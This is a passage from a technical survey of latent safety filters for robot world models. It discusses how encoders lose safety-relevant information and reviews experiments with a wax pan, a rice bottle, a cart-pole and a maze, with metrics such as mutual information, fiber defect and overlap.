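Here z′ is the predicted next latent. A negative V(z) means the model predicts a failure even if the robot takes the best available actions to avoid one. The filter checks each action the robot's usual policy proposes and takes over when V gets too low.

This works well if the latent contains the information relevant to safety. In one of their tests, a simulated car had to avoid an obstacle, and the encoder received an overhead image and the car's heading, which together give the full state. They report an F1 score of 0.984 for the filter's safety monitor, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses. But they warn that the filter can offer assurance only about failures in the robot's representation of the world.

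### One latent, one decision

Suppose the states s₁ and s₂ share a latent, and an action is safe in s₁ but unsafe in s₂. Any filter computed from the latent and the action gives the same answer in both states, so it is wrong in one of them. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, point out that this applies to classifiers, value functions, barrier functions (which certify that a system stays inside a safe region) and monitors of the world model's errors. More training data for the classifier doesn't help, and neither does randomising the filter's answer. A filter that accepts the action with probability p wrongly accepts it in s₂ with probability p and wrongly refuses it in s₁ with probability 1 − p, so its two error rates add up to 1.

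Safety information can be lost in the camera image or in the encoder. If the corridor is hidden from the robot's camera, K (clear) and W (with a person in it) produce the same image, and every encoder of that image gives them the same latent. Only another sensor or a longer history could distinguish them. If the person is visible but the encoder discards that information, a second encoder can recover it from the same image.

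A latent representation keeps enough information for safety if it meets both conditions of label-preserving bisimulation, one on labels and one on transitions between blocks. In robot experiments, encoders have violated each condition.

### Hot wax and hidden rice

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) distinguishes estimation gaps from prediction gaps. In an estimation gap, the observation doesn't show whether the current state is unsafe, so states with different labels share a latent. In a prediction gap, the observation shows a failure once it happens but not beforehand, so states with the same label share a latent even though they lead to different blocks.

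To study the estimation gap, Kim and colleagues had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. An infrared camera measured the heat, while a colour camera showed only some visible melting. They trained world models on 180 recorded lifts and built a filter on each model. In 20 trials, the filter with both cameras always lifted the pan, while the filter with only the colour camera left it on the hotplate 85% of the time.

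#### Measuring what the latent reveals

To diagnose such gaps, Kim and colleagues estimate the mutual information between the observation X and the safety label Y, which is the amount by which the observation reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures uncertainty about it, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. The difference between them is the information X gives about the label. In the estimate of this difference, the average prediction loss of a linear probe, a very simple classifier trained on the encoder's output, replaces H(Y|X). The loss can't be smaller than the true remaining uncertainty, so the estimate is a lower bound. Dividing it by H(Y) gives a score of at most 1.

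| Task | Sensor | Normalised mutual information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wax | Colour camera | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax | Infrared camera | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Wax | Both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Rice | Colour camera | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice | Touch sensor | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |
| Rice | Both | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.988 |

On the wax task, the colour camera gives a balanced accuracy of only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its plain accuracy of 87% may look adequate, but that figure doesn't give safe and unsafe cases equal weight, as balanced accuracy does.

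A high score shows that the latent contains the information, but a low score doesn't show that it's missing, because a linear probe can miss information that is stored nonlinearly. The probe also uses only the encoder's output, so an engineer can't tell from a low score whether to replace the camera or the encoder. In the wax task, physics makes the choice fairly clear.

#### Knowing what to do but not when

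Kim and colleagues also trained a model that receives only colour images but must reconstruct the infrared images as well. Its mutual information score was 0.15, no better than before, as expected if the colour images don't contain the temperature. Yet its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

The likely explanation is that infrared training taught the model what lifting does. The filter still couldn't detect when to lift. Failure corresponds to an infrared brightness of 0.75. With both cameras, the filter intervened at an average of 0.695 (standard deviation 0.073). With infrared training but only colour images as input, it intervened at an average of 0.522 (standard deviation 0.208).

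In a second diagnostic, the model receives three steps of history and then predicts 16 steps without new observations. With colour images only, it classified 83% of the wax outcomes correctly, compared with 98% with both cameras. About 90% of the outcomes were safe, so always predicting "safe" would have been more accurate than the colour-only model. Most of that model's errors were false alarms. In one recorded run, it predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating, which may explain why its filter so rarely lifted the pan.

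The model trained with infrared had an F1 score of 0.943 on this test, which Kim and colleagues describe as close to the 0.986 for both cameras. But always answering "safe" would score about 0.947 on the same outcomes, so the 20 successful lifts are much better evidence of improvement.

In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle heats up on a hot disk, and the colour image shows the damage only after the vehicle leaves. The filter trained on colour images alone kept the vehicle on the disk, where it overheated. The filter trained on both colour and infrared images drove it off in time.

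#### A filter that can't tell full from empty

In the test of the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. The colour camera showed spills clearly once they happened, which explains the score of 0.962, but it didn't show whether the bottle held any rice. A touch sensor on the gripper gave some evidence of whether it did. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model gave a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the movements that then caused a spill. The model with touch made this error once.

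The rollout test hardly shows this gap, because both models classified about 98% of the rice outcomes correctly. When they disagreed, the model with touch was right about 75% of the time.

Kim and colleagues then calibrated each filter on the 50 recorded spills, choosing a threshold that should let through about 12% of future spills.

| Sensor | Poured from a full bottle | Poured from an empty bottle |
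|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 14% | 18% |
| Colour camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

The colour-only filter treated full and empty bottles almost alike. It accepted 14% of the unsafe pours and refused 82% of the safe ones. These error rates add up to 96%, close to the 100% that results when safe and unsafe states share a latent. With touch, they add up to 54%. Calibration can therefore limit the harm from missing information, but the robot then refuses most of the safe work too.

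### Hazards that prediction leaves out

In the wax and rice experiments, the colour camera never recorded the crucial information, but encoders can also drop information that the observation does contain. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) studies encoders trained to predict their own next latent. To prevent collapse to a constant, designers add a term that keeps the latents spread out. The paper analyses a version that pushes the latents towards a standard normal distribution.

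They prove that an encoder can minimise both terms and still lose every unstable mode, a direction in which small deviations grow unless the controller corrects them. A two-variable example shows how. Let the action a change x and y as follows:

x_{t+1} = 2x_t + a_t
y_{t+1} = 0.5y_t + a_t

An encoder that keeps only y can predict its next latent exactly, since y doesn't depend on x. If y is normally distributed in the data, rescaling it also satisfies the spreading term. But without a correction, x doubles at every step and grows from 0.001 to more than 1 in ten steps. A controller that receives only y can't determine which correction x needs.

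This encoder meets the transition condition of bisimulation exactly, because the current block and the action determine the next block. However, it doesn't require states with the same latent to have the same labels. If "x is greater than 1" is the unsafe event, safe and unsafe states share a latent, and prediction error doesn't detect this. Reward-free classes lost information about the person in W for a similar reason.

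Trained encoders did better than this worst case. Toso and colleagues trained several on images of a cart balancing a pole. With encoders trained using the usual prediction and spreading terms, a standard linear controller designed from the latent model failed in all ten trials, but two planners that search over sequences of actions succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials. The latents therefore held enough information about the pole to balance it, but the model's local approximation was too poor for the linear controller.

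They fix this by training the encoder so that another network can reconstruct a whole sequence of actions from the first and last latent. With this loss, the linear controller succeeded every time. For linear systems, they prove that exact reconstruction keeps every direction that the actions can change within the length of the sequence. Exact reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the encoder keeps information about a hazard that the robot's actions can't move, such as a bystander or a wall.

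### The margin a latent certificate needs

Losing some information doesn't always rule out a guarantee. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, calculate what margin would make up for it. Let h(s) be a safety function that is 0 or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For each latent z, choose a reference state s_z among the reachable states with that latent. The fiber defect is how far safety can fall below this reference within the same block (a block is also called a fiber):

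D(z) = sup_s [ h(s_z) − h(s) ]

where s ranges over the reachable states in the block. If a barrier function φ satisfies φ(z) ≤ h(s_z), then h(s) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) for every one of those states. In one of their examples, the encoder drops a coordinate that never exceeds 0.8, and each unit of it lowers h by 0.5. The barrier reads 0.5, the reference has a hidden coordinate of 0, and the defect is 0.4. True safety is therefore at least 0.1.

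The latent model's own errors require another margin. Let γ be the largest error in the predicted motion of the latent, L the steepest slope of the barrier, and α the rate at which the barrier condition lets φ decay. A run that starts with φ no lower than −Lγ/α then satisfies

h(s) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D̄)

at all times, where D̄ is the largest defect of any reachable block. To turn this into a guarantee that h stays at 0 or above, the designer has to enforce a stricter barrier with both margins built in. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, had already derived the margin for model error. They avoid the defect by certifying only latents to which no unsafe state maps, but a lossy encoder may leave few such latents or none.

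If the hidden coordinate is unstable and safety keeps falling as it grows, the defect is infinite and no certificate exists. An encoder that keeps only a pole's angle and angular velocity has this problem when the constraint is to keep the cart on its track. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian simulate two runs with different cart positions and speeds but the same latent at every moment. The carts leave the track at opposite ends, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9 seconds.

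*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) proposes a filter that becomes more cautious when the world model's predictions turn out to be wrong. This can help when the model is poor, but the filter would not become more cautious in these two runs because the latent model makes no detectable error in either.

#### Adding the cart's position to the training target

Another experiment used small encoders that compress the cart and pole's four state variables into two numbers, the latent. Thirty were trained only to predict how the latent changes and to imitate an expert controller. Another thirty were also trained to make the cart's position recoverable from the latent.

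| Average or median over valid runs | Without the position target | With the position target |
|---|---|---|
| Error in recovered cart position (average) | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Latent-model error γ (average) | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Estimated fiber defect (median) | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with room for a guarantee | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The maximum of h is 1, so a defect of 0.8 is most of the largest possible safety margin. The encoders with the position target had slightly higher model error on average, so choosing an encoder by prediction error could have wrongly favoured those without it.

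The lost information caused few failures. Of the 60 controllers, 59 kept the cart on the track, including 29 of the 30 trained without the position target. But the encoders trained without that target provided no basis for proving that the cart would stay on the track. The estimates also come from sampled states, which may miss the worst state in a block, so even the better encoders have no certificate.

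### Counting safe actions that share a cell with unsafe ones

Computing the fiber defect requires the true state and a formula for safety. An engineer working with camera images usually has only logged actions and a record of which ones ended badly. A log also almost never contains two images with exactly the same latent to compare. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian therefore group similar latents and similar actions into cells and count what each cell contains.

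The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. Suppose a log contains equally many fast and slow drives in corridors K and W, and both corridors fall into the same latent cell. Only driving fast in W is unsafe. Fast drives in K share a cell with the unsafe drives, but slow drives in both corridors have a separate action bin. Only one of the three equally common safe combinations shares a cell with an unsafe one, so the overlap is 1/3.

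The overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter with one decision per cell must refuse if it accepts no unsafe transition in the log. To prove this, let cell j contain a_j safe and b_j unsafe transitions. A filter that accepts no unsafe transition has to refuse every cell with b_j > 0, and with it all the safe transitions there. The share of safe transitions that it refuses is therefore at least

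Σ_{j: b_j > 0} a_j / Σ_j a_j

which is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly those cells accepts no unsafe transition and reaches this minimum.

#### Three places to use the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three designs in a simulated U-shaped maze. A planner pushes a ball towards a goal, and each episode has one obstacle in a random place. The encoders receive two camera images and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images show the obstacle. An action consists of five pushes and is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the obstacle during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

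In the simplest design, the filter uses the planner's latent, which the world model learns without safety labels. In the second, the world model's training loss also includes a term for predicting the safety label, so the planner and filter could share the latent. The third keeps the original world model and trains a separate encoder on safety labels for the filter. In the driving tests, however, the planner always used the original world model, and only the filter changed.

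Each filter scores an action with a trained classifier and refuses it if the score is too high. The threshold is the 11th lowest score among 598 unsafe actions from separate episodes. If a new unsafe action comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 599, so its chance of scoring below the threshold is at most 11/599, or about 1.8%. This bound holds for any latent, so the filters can be compared fairly by how many safe actions they refuse.

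| Measure | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Unsafe actions accepted, obstacle only | 0.153 | 0.116 | 0.029 |
| Safe actions refused | 0.302 | 0.318 | 0.161 |
| Goals reached | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Episodes that ended in a contact | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

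The separate encoder had less than half the overlap of the others, and its filter rejected about half as many safe actions. The planner reached as many goals with this filter as with no filter, and contacts fell from 48% to 7% of episodes. The other filters allowed fewer contacts, mainly because they stopped the ball in more than 60% of the episodes with a reachable goal.

Adding safety labels to the world model's loss lowered the overlap by only about 0.02, and the filter blocked slightly more safe actions than the one on the planner's latent.

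#### What happened to the obstacle

A more specific test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the obstacle's position. The proposed action was unsafe in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent separated none of the pairs, rejecting the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepting it in both scenes of the other 116. The filter on the jointly trained latent separated 10% of the pairs, and the filter on the safety latent separated 86%.

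The obstacle was visible in the images, so the encoder had discarded the information about it. In the planner's latent space, the typical distance between the two scenes of a pair was about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between unsafe scenes from different pairs. This encoder was trained with the action-reconstruction loss of Toso and colleagues. The result is consistent with the limitation of their theorem, because the actions that control the ball don't move the obstacle.

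An encoder that predicted exactly should have kept the obstacle, however. A ball that hits it ends up in a different place from a ball that rolls on, so if the latent contains the ball's position, the two scenes lead to different latents and can't share a block under the transition condition. The trained encoder merged them, so it only approximates the condition, probably because collisions with the obstacle are too rare to affect the average prediction loss much.

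The calibrated bound does not reveal this failure. The filter on the planner's latent accepted only 1.8% of all unsafe actions but 15.3% of those that were unsafe because of the obstacle. Most of the calibration cases may have involved walls, which never move, so the filter could detect those cases from the ball's position and velocity.

#### How far the comparison reaches

The results come from one maze and one world model. Mootz and colleagues trained the separate encoder three times, but the planner's latent and the jointly trained latent each come from a single training run. Some of the separate encoder's advantage could also come from its architecture rather than its use of labels. It is a convolutional network with a latent of 20 numbers, trained to predict braking time as well as safety, while the others are vision transformers with latents of 192 numbers.

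The weak effect of joint training may not hold in other systems either. In the cart experiment, a safety term in the encoder's loss reduced the estimated defect by a factor of about 25. But that term had ten times the weight of the policy term, its target was the exact cart position instead of a yes-or-no label, and the encoder received the physical state directly. In the maze, the label loss had a weight of 1, and Mootz and colleagues report no other weights.

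The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. Combining 100 latent clusters with 9 action bins gives 900 cells for 96,000 transitions, or more than 100 transitions per cell on average. A single unsafe transition is enough for all the safe transitions in its cell to count toward the overlap. About 17% of the logged transitions are unsafe, so the overlap would be almost 1 if transitions were assigned to cells at random.

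| Latent clusters | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52–0.54 |
| 100 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| 200 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.78–0.81 | 0.37 |

The separate encoder is best at every resolution, but the order of the other two changes. Splitting cells can only lower the overlap, which reaches 0 when every transition has its own cell. A value such as 0.45 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other overlaps at the same resolution and on the same data.

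The share of safe actions refused doesn't depend only on lost information either. When Mootz and colleagues gave the same small classifier the full state, including the obstacle's position, it refused 25.9% of safe actions, compared with 16.1% when it used the separate safety latent. The full state can't contain less information than a latent computed from it, so the encoder must have put the information into a form that a small classifier can use more easily.

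The calibration used random actions, so its bound doesn't cover the planner's actions, which follow a different distribution. The planner tests also paired the separate encoder with the classifier trained with it, which refused 19.4% of safe test actions instead of 16.1%.

### When a safety encoder keeps too little

Training on safety labels can also discard information that safety depends on. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user show the robot an image of a situation to avoid. The filter then measures how similar the current latent is to that image's latent. In a simulation of a car that drives at a constant speed, using similarity in the world model's own latent gave a false-positive rate of 48%. The other reported rates imply that "positive" means safe, so the filter apparently classified almost half of the unsafe states as safe.

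Agrawal and colleagues added a projector, a small network trained so that similarity between latents reflects the distance between car positions. This reduced the false-positive rate to 8.2%. When the filter used the projected latent to measure similarity and the original latent to plan its actions, it kept the car safe for 92.4% of the safe starting states. This fell to 50.4% when the filter received only the projected latent.

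They attribute the drop to the car's heading, which the projection had discarded. The projected latent still contained enough information to label whether the car was in the forbidden area, but the filter also needs the heading to predict whether the car's next transitions will take it there. The safety encoder in the maze had two protections against this loss, since it received the ball's velocity directly and its labels described what happened after each action.
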